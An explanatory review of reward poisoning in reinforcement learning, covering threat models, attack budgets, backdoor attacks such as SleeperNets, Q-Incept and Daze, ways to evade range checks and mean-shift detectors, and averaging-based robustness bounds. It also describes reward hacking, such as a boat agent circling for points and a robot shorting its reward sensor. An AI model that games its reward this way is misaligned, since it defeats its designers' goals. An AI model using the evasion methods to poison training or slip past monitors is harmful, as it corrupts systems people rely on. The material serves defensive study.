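# Reward poisoning during reinforcement learning: how hidden corruption works, when averaging defeats it, and whether deep learning amplifies it

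## What is reward poisoning, and what does the attacker control?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn the most reward over time. Engineers use the method for game playing, robot control and recommendation systems. They also use it to train chatbots, with rewards that come from human ratings.

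Reward poisoning means deliberately altering those rewards during training so that the agent learns something else. An attacker can do this without changing the agent's code or environment, because the rewards are the agent's only evidence about which behaviour is worth repeating.

### A task small enough to solve by hand

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses a task with two states, A and B. A state is the situation the agent is in. In either state, the agent can stay or move to the other one. Staying earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy here is to always stay.

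Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times, usually by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. Ma and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so an agent that always stays collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible from then on. Staying therefore has a Q-value of 10. Moving earns nothing now and puts the agent, one step later, in a state that also has a value of 10, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The difference of 1 between the best action and the next best is the action gap, which an attacker who wants a different policy has to reverse.

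The learner in this experiment worked from four stored records, one for each combination of state and action. Ma and colleagues solved for the smallest change to the four rewards, measured by Euclidean distance, that would make moving beat staying by a margin of 1. The solution swaps the rewards, so that staying gives 0 and moving gives 1. An agent that learns from these records moves back and forth between A and B forever and earns nothing in the real task. Both poisoned values also occur as rewards in the clean task. The reward range is the interval from the lowest to the highest clean reward, and its width is R (here 1). In-range corruption keeps every reward inside that interval.

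A margin of 1 is more than the attacker needs. The two states are symmetric, so the action with the higher immediate reward is better, and shifting each reward by 0.51 is enough to reverse which action that is.

| Rewards in the records | Stay pays | Move pays | Q(stay) | Q(move) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | stay |
| Swapped | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | move |
| Shifted by 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 5.08 | 5.10 | move |
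| Shaped | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | stay |

The last row shows reward shaping, an older technique for speeding up learning, which Ma and colleagues ran on the same records for comparison. It changed all four rewards by 1, as the swap did, but staying remained the best action. Knowing the size of a change therefore helps little unless we also know which actions it favours.

### From a table to a network

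Most agents do not start with a complete set of records. They estimate Q-values as they go, and Q-learning is the textbook algorithm for doing so. It keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action, which makes it a tabular learner. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then updates a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

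The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new evidence changes the old estimate. Only part of the bracket is new evidence, because it adds one observed reward to a value from the table itself. Updating estimates from existing estimates is called bootstrapping.

Under attack, the update uses r + δ instead of r, which shifts the entry by an extra α · δ. If the estimates in the two-state task are already correct and the attacker wipes out one reward for staying in A, then δ = −1. With α = 0.1, the estimate for staying falls from 10 to 9.9, and the agent continues to stay. With α = 0.9, the rate Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) used in their experiments in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, the estimate falls to 9.1. A second wiped-out reward lowers it to about 8.3, below the estimate of 9 for moving.

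A table is impractical for an Atari game, where the state is a screen image and the agent would have to learn about every image separately. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues fed the last four frames of a game to a network that outputs one Q-value per action. For each stored experience, the training program computes the same target as before, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), using an earlier version of the network's weights. It then takes a gradient step, which adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between that target and the network's current estimate.

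A corrupted reward enters through r, as it does in the table, where an update changes only one cell. Here the same weights are used for all states, so a gradient step also changes the estimates for states whose rewards the attacker never altered.

That early system kept a memory of the most recent million frames and trained on random batches of 32 experiences from it, so one corrupted reward could take part in many updates. It also changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 to keep the gradients on a similar scale across games, so a poisoned reward of 50 would have reached the network as a 1. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys this method alongside other deep methods that use gradient steps to adjust the policy directly. Those methods also learn from rewards, so they are exposed to the same attack.

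### Between the environment and the learner

Zhang and colleagues set out the threat model that most later work shares. At each step, the agent chooses an action in state s, and the environment moves to the next state and produces a reward r. The attacker observes all of this and adds δ to the reward. The agent then receives the true next state and the altered reward r + δ, and updates. In their running example, the agent walks along a corridor of five cells. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. Without interference, the agent learns to walk right. The attacker wants it to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end.

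If δ depends only on the state and the action, the poisoned rewards define a second, consistent task. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) built the attacks in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* on this observation. The agent learns to solve the second task well instead of the intended one, so the attacker can predict what behavior training will produce without knowing the learner's internal workings.

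An attacker can corrupt the rewards, the agent's actions before they take effect, or the way the environment responds to those actions (*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, 2026). Rewards are the easier target, at least in theory. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker who can change rewards by any amount can always make a chosen policy optimal, but cannot always do so by changing the environment's responses.

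### What attackers know, when they act and what they want

The literature divides attackers into white-box and black-box but uses the labels inconsistently. The white-box attacker of Zhang and colleagues knows everything except future randomness, including the environment, the learning algorithm and the current Q-table. The attacker of Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) distinguishes the two types only by whether the attacker knows the learner's model, and neither type needs to know the environment beforehand.

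In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker can succeed without initially knowing the environment or the learners. The attacker faces a series of agents that train one after another on the same task. It assumes only that they are no-regret learners, meaning that their average shortfall against the best fixed policy goes to zero over time. The attacker replaces the early agents' rewards with coin flips, which makes them explore the whole environment, and watches what they find. It uses these observations to build a model of the environment, then poisons the remaining agents' rewards, needing not much more poisoning than the best white-box attack. Xu, Zeng and Singh's attacker is more limited in one respect, because it lacks the memory or computing power to learn from past steps, though it knows which states and actions exist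 and sees the current step.

Attacks also differ in when the attacker can change the rewards. Ma and colleagues let the attacker edit a finished dataset before any learning starts. Zhang and colleagues consider that the easier problem, since the attacker has all the data at once. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends attacks on stored datasets to deep learners whose algorithm the attacker does not know. An online attacker must choose each δ as the reward arrives and, if the agent updates after every step, cannot go back and change an earlier reward. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) consider a middle case in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, where the attacker waits for an episode to finish and edits the record before the agent trains on it.

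An online attacker can also adapt to what the learner has learned so far. Zhang and colleagues call an attack adaptive if δ depends on the learner's current Q-table, and non-adaptive if δ depends only on the state, the action and the next state. Adaptive attacks can be far faster if the attacker is allowed to change each reward by enough.

The attacker's simplest aim is damage. Xu, Zeng and Singh try to make the best policy that the agent finds during training as poor as possible, no matter which poor policy results. Most of the theory assumes a more demanding attacker, who wants the agent to learn a particular behaviour, called the target policy. Xu and Singh (2023) pursued that aim against deep learners in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Zhang and colleagues allow the target policy to specify actions in only a handful of states, which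 is probably closer to what a real saboteur would want.

The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the agent observes a chosen signal, called the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues give the example of a car that drives normally until it sees the trigger, then turns right and leaves the road. The agent must perform well without the trigger, or the developers would not deploy it. The attacker in Rathbun and colleagues' work edits stored observations and actions as well as rewards, so the attack goes beyond reward poisoning in the narrow sense.

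### Measuring the attack

An attacker who could change every reward at will would usually win easily, so results are informative only when the attacker has a limited budget. Three kinds of budget are common.

The per-step bound, Δ, is the most the attacker may change any single reward. The swap in the two-state task needs Δ = 1, while the smaller shift needs only 0.51. Even with a small Δ, the attacker can push a reward outside the task's normal range. In the corridor, for example, adding 0.2 to the reward at the goal produces 1.2, a value that never occurs in the clean task and that a simple check would catch.

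The corruption rate, ε, is the fraction of rewards that the attacker alters. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) measures it over all time steps, so a low ε can hide heavy corruption of a rarely tried action. For example, suppose an agent trains for 10,000 steps and tries an unpromising action in a particular state 100 times. An attacker who corrupts all 100 of those rewards has altered 1% of all steps but 100% of the samples for that state-action pair, which are the agent's only direct evidence of the action's reward in that state.

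Total corruption, C, is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards over all of training. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure. For the four records above, C is 4 under the swap and 2.04 under the smaller shift. With ε counted over all T steps of training, C is at most Δ · ε · T. C doesn't show how the attacker spreads the changes. Changing one reward in a hundred by 50 gives the same C as changing every reward by 0.5, but a change of 50 would be easy to spot in a task that pays between 0 and 1.

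For online attacks, the growth rate of C matters most. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a task attackable only if the attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes while C grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Where the task allows, the attacker can achieve this by leaving the rewards for the target actions unchanged and lowering the rewards for all other actions. As the agent settles into the target policy, it takes other actions less often, so the attacker has fewer rewards to alter.

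In the two-state task, an attacker who must keep rewards within the allowed range can't make staying look worse than moving just by lowering the reward for staying. Moving already gives a reward of 0, the lowest allowed, so staying would have to give less than 0. The attacker must instead raise the reward for moving throughout training, so C grows in proportion to the length of training.

Notation and measures of attack size vary between papers, so two attacks reported as "small" may be small in different senses. Xu, Zeng and Singh write C for the number of altered steps and B for the largest single change. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues average the changes over all steps and add a penalty for each step on which a learner departs from the target policy. The letter ε often stands for the agent's exploration rate or for the margin by which the target policy must outperform other policies.

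### Ways in

Attackers can most obviously corrupt rewards through feedback from the public. Recommendation systems turn clicks, purchases and viewing time into rewards, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a conversational system may treat a user's mood as one. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot compliments a hostile user, who feigns anger, which the system reads as a negative reward. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues describe a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews so that a shopping platform's ranking system learns to promote the seller's product. Xu, Zeng and Singh raise the possibility of an attack through human raters in robot control. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies a related attack, tampering with the stored human preferences that developers use in place of an explicit reward.

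An attacker can also act further up the supply chain. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give the example of training on an untrusted simulator, where someone else controls the reward channel. Rathbun and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot change the simulator's source code but tampers with the training data it generates. Whoever supplies the simulator could alter every reward the agent gets, which makes them much more powerful than one dishonest user, who supplies a small part of the feedback and sees little of the rest. An attack that needs the learner's Q-table at every step doesn't fit either of them very well and is better read as a worst case.

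Zhang and colleagues give one real example of reward poisoning, the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users corrupted shortly after its release by deliberately teaching it misogynistic and racist remarks. The example fits only loosely, because the users acted in public and Zhang and colleagues identify no reward that the users altered. It shows hostile users steering a system that learned from them, which supports the worry about public feedback, but it provides almost no evidence about hidden changes to a numerical reward.

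### Bad rewards without an attacker, and attacks without training

Rewards can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gave an early formal statement of this problem. In one of its examples, an agent in a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, though it lost every race. In another, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Both are examples of reward hacking, in which the agent's search for reward finds and exploits an existing flaw. In reward poisoning, a person chooses the corruption to bring about some outcome and may revise it as the agent learns.

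Everitt and colleagues proved that, in both problems, no agent can do well in general without some assumption about what the corruption looks like. For any task with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is a mirror task in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but the corruption produces the same observed rewards. The agent receives identical data in both, so whatever true reward it gains in one task it loses in the other. Its worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof does not depend on where the corruption comes from, and it holds even though every observed reward stays between 0 and 1.

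Work on poisoning often assumes that observed and true rewards differ by at most a small amount, Δ. Everitt and colleagues considered this assumption but rejected it because all of their examples violate it. The circling boat, for instance, collects a high observed reward while its true reward is zero. The assumption suits an attacker who is trying to hide, but a broken sensor's errors can be large.

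Attacks on an agent that is already trained differ from poisoning because they leave its policy unchanged. Ma and colleagues describe one against an agent playing Pong, in which the attacker changes a few pixels so that the agent moves its paddle down when it should go up. As Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues observe, the harm ends as soon as the attack does. Poisoning changes the policy, so the harm outlasts the attacker's access. With a backdoor, training makes the agent respond to a trigger, but someone must still present that trigger after deployment.

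The distinction between poisoning an agent's training and attacking a trained agent is less clear for agents that keep learning once in use. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* concerns agents that adapt to a new task using a running record of recent actions and rewards. The attacker corrupts those rewards at test time, after the agent has been trained, but the attack is otherwise reward poisoning because the corrupted rewards still shape what the agent learns about its current task.

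## What makes corrupted rewards hard to notice?

Researchers often call a poisoning attack stealthy, but they mean different things by the word, and an attack can be stealthy in one sense but not in the others. Some mean that every corrupted reward is a value the task could have produced anyway. Others mean that the attacker changes few rewards, or changes them only slightly. In work on backdoors, the word usually means that the trained agent still performs its normal task well.

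### Three standards of stealth

Rathbun and colleagues built their backdoor attack, Q-Incept, to stay in range. If L and U are the lowest and highest rewards the clean task can give, every altered reward must satisfy

L ≤ r + δ ≤ U

In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) apply the same constraint to a task with rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker's change δ to a reward r must lie between −r and 1 − r, so that the corrupted reward also stays between 0 and 1. The attacker therefore cannot raise a reward of 1 or lower a reward of 0.

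Limits on the number and size of changes look different:

|δ| ≤ Δ at every step, and δ ≠ 0 on at most ε · T of the T steps

Xu and colleagues impose both limits, and also cap the total change per episode, to make the attack stealthy. They tested attacks that altered between 0.5% and 20% of steps. However, they set the largest single change above the average per-step range of rewards, because smaller changes might not have affected learning. Their limits also don't keep rewards within the range a task can produce. In CartPole, one of their test tasks, every step gives a reward of exactly 1, so any change produces an impossible reward.

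The performance standard compares two trained agents, one poisoned and one clean. The attacker tries to make

the average over states s of |V_poisoned(s) − V_clean(s)|

as small as possible, where V(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s onward in the real task, with no trigger present. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, acknowledge that stealth has several possible definitions and choose this one for their attack, also called SleeperNets. It puts no limit on the rewards that the agent receives during training.

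| Attack | Rewards in range? | Few or small changes? | Normal performance kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping all four rewards in the two-state task | yes | no | no |
| Attacks by Xu and colleagues | not guaranteed | few | no, the aim is damage |
| SleeperNets | no | few, but sometimes large | yes |
| Q-Incept | yes | few in most tests | yes |

Someone who watches the rewards could catch SleeperNets, but someone who only tests the finished agent would probably miss it. Testing the agent could reveal the swap, which someone who only watches the rewards would probably miss, at least if the rewards vary enough to hide it.

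### Checking the range

The simplest way to monitor rewards is to flag any that fall below a lower limit L or above an upper limit U. Rathbun and colleagues describe this rule in their work on Q-Incept. If the defender knows the task's true limits, the rule never raises a false alarm, because every uncorrupted reward falls within them.

It works well against earlier backdoor attacks because they rely on very large rewards. Rathbun and colleagues illustrate why with a task in which the agent makes a single choice. One action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, while the attacker's target action ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.99, the first action has a discounted return of 99. When the trigger is present, TrojDRL, an early attack, gives a fixed reward of +c for the target action and −c for any other, so c would have to exceed 49.5 to make the target action the better choice.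 SleeperNets adjusts the reward to cancel whatever the agent expects to earn later, so in this task it would give the first action a reward of −99.

The effect is milder in a real game but still obvious. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards during training lie between 0 and 1, the unconstrained versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards from about −5 to +6.

Reward clipping, which replaces any reward outside fixed limits with the nearest limit, has a similar effect without raising an alarm. If the training program clips rewards to between 0 and 1, the target action in the example above can earn at most 1, while the good action is still worth 99. Both earlier attacks lost much of their effect on Q\*bert under this constraint, though Q-Incept, which also alters stored actions, succeeded.

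Clipping is a less reliable safeguard than this suggests, because its limits rarely match the task's own. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes how a widely used deep learning method clips rewards. For Atari games, the program keeps only the sign of each reward, as Mnih and colleagues did. A corrupted −5 in Q\*bert becomes −1, which is still outside the game's range. Clipping can also enlarge a tiny corruption. If an attacker adds 0.01 to a reward of 0, the program turns the result into 1.

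For robot-control tasks, the program divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, then usually clips the result to between −10 and 10. If that standard deviation were 5 in a task whose normal rewards range from 0 to 1, a corrupted reward of 50 would not be clipped. A large corrupted reward also raises the standard deviation, which shrinks the uncorrupted rewards that follow.

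Clipping can't remove corruption that an attacker adds afterwards. The Atari program clips rewards as they leave the game, and Q-Incept edits the agent's stored experience later.

### What a range check misses

A range check compares each reward with the limits of the whole task, so it ignores where the reward occurred. In the five-cell corridor, an attacker could give the agent the goal's reward of 1 for walking into the wall at the other end, and every reward would stay in range. A defender who knows the correct reward for each move would notice immediately. In-range corruption is hard to spot only when uncorrupted rewards vary randomly, because a 0 in place of a 1 could then have occurred by chance.

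Even Q-Incept may be easier to detect than Rathbun and colleagues suggest. They describe its rewards on Q\*bert as indistinguishable from natural ones, based on a plot of the reward values. But when the attack raises a reward, it lowers the previous one to compensate. With γ = 0.99, raising a 0 to 1 can turn a preceding 1 into 0.01. A check on the minimum and maximum reward would miss that value, but in a game whose clipped rewards are all 0 or 1, a check against the list of legal values would catch it.

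An attacker can plant a backdoor without altering any rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Daze that does this. When the agent sees the trigger and doesn't take the target action, the malicious simulator replaces the agent's chosen actions with random ones for several steps. The agent does badly and earns low rewards, which are correct for what happened in the simulator. This is not reward poisoning in the strict sense, but it plants the same kind of behaviour, and a defender who monitors only reward values would miss it.

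### Detecting a shift in the mean

Suppose an action in some state gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, as when a user clicks on half the links a website recommends. An attacker flips 2% of all samples from 1 to 0. Every reward is still a valid 0 or 1, but the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.48.

A defender who knows that the clean mean is 0.5 can test for this. After n samples, chance alone gives the observed mean a standard error of about 0.5/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm if the observed mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.5. To catch the attack 80% of the time (80% power), the defender needs the poisoned mean to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The shift must therefore equal about 2.8 standard errors:

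0.02 ≈ 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so n ≈ 4,900

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, uses the same normal approximation for tests of this kind. By the time the defender has 4,900 samples, the attacker has flipped about 98 rewards. The required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the shift:

| Samples flipped from 1 to 0 | Poisoned mean | Samples needed | Rewards flipped by then |
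|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 190 | 19 |
| 2% | 0.48 | 4,900 | 98 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 19,600 | 196 |
| 0.1% | 0.499 | 1,960,000 | 1,960 |

A patient attacker can flip more rewards in total before the defender is likely to notice, but each flip changes the average less.

The calculation assumes independent samples and a single test at the end, but rewards from the same episode are often related, and a defender who tests repeatedly during training has more chances to raise a false alarm. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tunes its tests on reference data so that both single and repeated tests raise a false alarm 5% of the time. This requires reference data that the defender can trust. In its experiments, too, smaller drops in reward took more data to detect.

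### When there is no clean baseline

If the attacker flips rewards at random from the first sample, the defender sees a stream of 0s and 1s with a mean of 0.48. An uncorrupted action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.48 produces a stream with the same distribution, so no statistical test can tell the two apart, however many samples the defender collects. To detect the corruption, the defender needs outside information, such as a trusted second source of rewards or knowledge of how the task works.

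Corruption is easier to detect if it starts partway through training, because the defender can use the earlier rewards as a baseline. The defender must estimate the mean reward both before and after the change, so the test needs about 9,800 samples from each period. This assumes the defender knows when the corruption began.

*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) presents a test that does not need a known starting point. A multi-armed bandit is a task with one state, in which the learner repeatedly chooses between actions called arms, each with its own fixed distribution of rewards. Each time an arm's average reward is updated, the test puts an interval around it, and the intervals narrow as samples accumulate. If the rewards are uncorrupted, all of an arm's intervals should contain its true mean, so the test raises an alarm if they have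 no point in common. In the paper's simulations, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run was limited to 5%.

Most earlier bandit attacks fail this test because they push an arm's rewards down as training proceeds, which makes its average drift too far. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test caught a commonly used attack with high probability. An attacker can avoid detection by subtracting the same amount from every reward an arm gives, starting with the first. The arm's average then changes over time exactly as it would without the attack.

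However, the attack that Wang and colleagues designed leaves the first reward of the whole run unaltered, which limits what the attacker can do. With their settings for ten arms, an undetected attacker can lower the long-run average of the arm that produced that reward to only about 0.36 below it. If the target arm's mean is lower than that, the attack will probably fail against two standard bandit algorithms. But Wang and colleagues also constructed learning algorithms against which an undetected attack almost always succeeds. Their rewards have no upper or lower limit, so where rewards are bounded, a corrupted reward could pass this detection test and still fall outside the valid range.

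### Corruption in a few states

Averaging rewards over the whole task can also hide heavy corruption of a rarely tried action. Suppose an agent trains for a million steps and one state-action pair accounts for 1,000 of them. Rewards are again 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5 everywhere. If the attacker flips 10% of that pair's rewards from 1 to 0, the pair's mean falls to 0.4, but the overall mean falls by only 0.0001. Detecting the overall shift would take about 196 million samples, while a test on that pair alone would need about 190.

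But the defender doesn't know which pair to test. Testing 1,000 pairs at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms with no attacker present. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of samples needed to detect a 10% flip from 190 to about 600. Many pairs may never be sampled that often. With 100 samples, even a single test at the 5% level reliably detects only shifts of about 0.14 or more.

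The attacker can also make changes that cancel out. For example, the swap in the two-state task leaves the average of the four rewards at 0.5. The overall average also rises without an attack when the agent is learning successfully. Testing each state-action pair separately avoids both problems but requires a baseline for every pair. That is rarely practical when the states are screen images, because the agent sees most of them only once. The defender would have to group similar images, and an attack on a small part of a group would again barely change the group's average.

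These difficulties help the attacker hide, but the attacker must still trade harm against concealment. If a learner uses only the average reward for each state-action pair, an attacker can change the learner's behaviour only by shifting those averages, and a test on each pair can detect that shift. Suppose two actions have average rewards of 0.5 and 0.4. To make the better one look worse by lowering its rewards, the attacker must reduce its average by more than 0.1, which a defender with a clean baseline can detect in about 190 samples. If the gap between the actions is only 0.01, the attacker can hide for about 19,600 samples, but in a one-step choice the agent then loses only 0.01 in average reward each time it picks the wrong action.

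The conflict is weaker for a learner that reacts strongly to individual rewards. Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.9 changed its choice in the two-state task after two wiped-out rewards. If the rewards were noisy, no test of the mean would detect two changes.

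## Why does averaging protect a tabular learner?

In the two-state task, two wiped-out rewards were enough to mislead an agent with a learning rate of 0.9. The learning rate determines how many past rewards a Q-value averages over. When the average covers many rewards, each has little weight, so an attacker who corrupts only a few can't change the Q-value much.

### Q-learning as a weighted average

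Each update mixes a new target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), into an old estimate that is already a mixture of earlier targets. After n updates of one entry at a constant learning rate α, it equals

(1 − α)ⁿ · Q₀ + α · [ target n + (1 − α) · target n−1 + (1 − α)² · target n−2 + … ]

where Q₀ is the starting value. With α = 0.1, the latest target has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09 and the one before that 0.081.

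The learning rate can also shrink as the agent gathers samples. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018) give the weight of the i-th target as its own learning rate, αᵢ, multiplied by 1 minus the rate of each later update. Suppose the first three rates are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The first target then has a weight of 1 × 1/2 × 2/3, the second 1/2 × 2/3 and the third 1/3, all of which equal 1/3. In general, a rate of 1/n at the nth update gives a plain average of the targets.

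A constant learning rate α gives an exponentially weighted average, and we can work out which plain average would be equally noisy. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, which covers the same kind of average as used in factory monitoring, shows that its long-run variance is σ² · α/(2 − α) if single observations are independent and have variance σ². A plain average of n observations has variance σ²/n, so the two match when n = (2 − α)/α. *EWMACHART Statement*, a page in the manual for SAS's statistics software, gives the same rule as α = 2/(n + 1).

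| Learning rate | Equivalent number of samples | Immediate effect of changing one reward by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 0.01 |
| 1/n, at the 1,000th sample | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Plain averaging gives the most protection but learns slowly. Jin and colleagues point out that equal weights keep inaccurate early value estimates in the average. Even-Dar and Mansour proved in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (2003) that with a rate of 1/n, training time can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With a rate of 1/n^ω, where ω is between 1/2 and 1, it grows only polynomially, and the learner still averages over a growing number of samples. With ω = 0.7, the rate after 10,000 updates is about 0.0016, which corresponds to averaging roughly 1,260 samples.

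### From altered rewards to a changed policy

Suppose that the agent uses plain averages, that every reward stays within a range of width R, and that at every point in training the attacker has altered at most a fraction ε of the samples for each state-action pair.

The attacker alters at most a fraction ε of the reward samples for each state-action pair and changes each sample by at most R, so the pair's mean reward moves by at most εR.

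A Q-value also depends on the rewards that come later. Let E be the largest error that the corruption causes in any Q-value after long training. Each Q-value is an average reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The reward part is wrong by at most εR. The value of the next state is the highest Q-value there, so it is wrong by at most E. Therefore

E ≤ εR + γE, which gives E ≤ εR/(1 − γ)

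This equals the discounted sum of an error of εR on every future step, εR + γεR + γ²εR + ⋯.

In the worst case, the best action's Q-value falls by this amount and the next best action's rises by it. The best action therefore stays best if

action gap > 2εR/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, no Q-value moves by more than 0.1, so a gap above 0.2 is safe. With γ = 0.99, Q-values can move by up to 1, so the gap must be above 2. The share of corrupted rewards is the same, but the agent's horizon is about ten times longer, so errors add up over more steps.

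Gaps can also grow with the horizon. No gap can exceed R/(1 − γ), the difference between earning the highest reward forever and earning the lowest reward forever. The condition requires the gap to be more than a fraction 2ε of this maximum. For ε = 0.01 that is 2%, or 0.2 out of 10 in the first case and 2 out of 100 in the second.

### When the condition is exact and when it is too cautious

An agent chooses once between two roads and then stays on the one it chose. On every step, the left road gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.53 and the right road with probability 0.50; otherwise the reward is 0. With γ = 0.99, the Q-values are 53 and 50. An attacker changes 1% of the left road's samples from 1 to 0 and 1% of the right road's from 0 to 1. The condition is exact in this task, and it predicts that a gap of 3 is large enough to withstand the attack. The values become 52 and 51, so the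 agent still goes left. If the left road's probability were 0.515, the gap would be 1.5, and the same attack would produce values of 50.5 and 51, so the agent would go right.

The condition is much stricter than necessary in the two-state task. With a gap of 1 and γ = 0.9, it guarantees safety only while ε is below 5%. If the attacker corrupts a fraction ε of each pair's samples evenly over training, the average reward is 1 − ε for staying and ε for moving, so moving becomes the better action only when ε exceeds 50%. The condition covers a worst case in which corruption lowers later rewards after the best action and raises them after the other. Here both actions lead to states with the same value, so errors in later rewards affect both equally and cancel. With γ = 0.99, the guaranteed limit drops to 0.5%, while the true threshold remains at 50%.

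Even when the gap is too small and the agent switches to a worse action, averaging limits the damage. The corruption can make any policy's expected total look better or worse by at most εR/(1 − γ). The agent picks the policy that looks best, so its true loss is at most twice that. With ε = 0.01, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 out of a maximum possible total of 10.

This limits only the loss of reward, and the attacker may care about something else. If two products earn a shopping platform nearly the same reward, a dishonest seller can switch their ranking with little corruption. The seller then gets the sales even though the platform loses almost no reward.

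### Attacks that adapt to the learner

Under an adaptive attack, the corrupted rewards may have no fixed average. Zhang and colleagues proved a guarantee for this case, using the per-step bound Δ instead of the fraction ε. Under the conditions described below, every Q-value eventually stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of its correct value, no matter how the attacker times the changes.

The proof compares the real learner with two imaginary ones. All three start with the same table, use the same learning rates and go through the same sequence of states and actions. One imaginary learner always receives r + Δ and the other r − Δ, and the real learner's reward is always between theirs. Each new estimate is a mixture of the old estimate and the target, and raising a reward or an earlier estimate can never lower the result. The real learner's table therefore stays between the other two after every update.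 Each imaginary learner's rewards are shifted by a constant, so the standard convergence theorem applies. Their tables converge to the correct Q-values plus and minus Δ/(1 − γ), and the real table must end up between these limits.

Zhang and colleagues derive two thresholds from this result and call them infeasibility certificates:

- **Strong certificate:** Δ₁ is (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest action gap in any state. If Δ is below Δ₁, the agent eventually learns the best policy.
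- **Weak certificate:** Δ₂ is (1 − γ)/2 times the largest shortfall of the attacker's target action, compared with the best action, in any state. If Δ is below Δ₂, the attacker cannot make the agent keep to the whole target policy, though the agent may not settle on the best policy either.

For example, suppose the attacker wants the learner to choose the second-best action in two states, where the gaps are 0.2 and 2. With γ = 0.9, Δ₁ is 0.01 and Δ₂ is 0.1. An attacker with Δ = 0.05 might succeed in the first state but can't succeed in both.

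The strong certificate becomes the gap condition if we replace Δ with εR. In a plain average, changing 1% of the rewards by 1 has the same long-run effect as changing all of them by 0.01. But the theorem doesn't directly cover rare, large changes. An in-range attacker may change a single reward by as much as R, and setting Δ = R gives a bound of R/(1 − γ). This is the full width of the possible Q-values, so it rules nothing out. To get a useful guarantee against this attacker, we need the limit on the fraction of altered samples.

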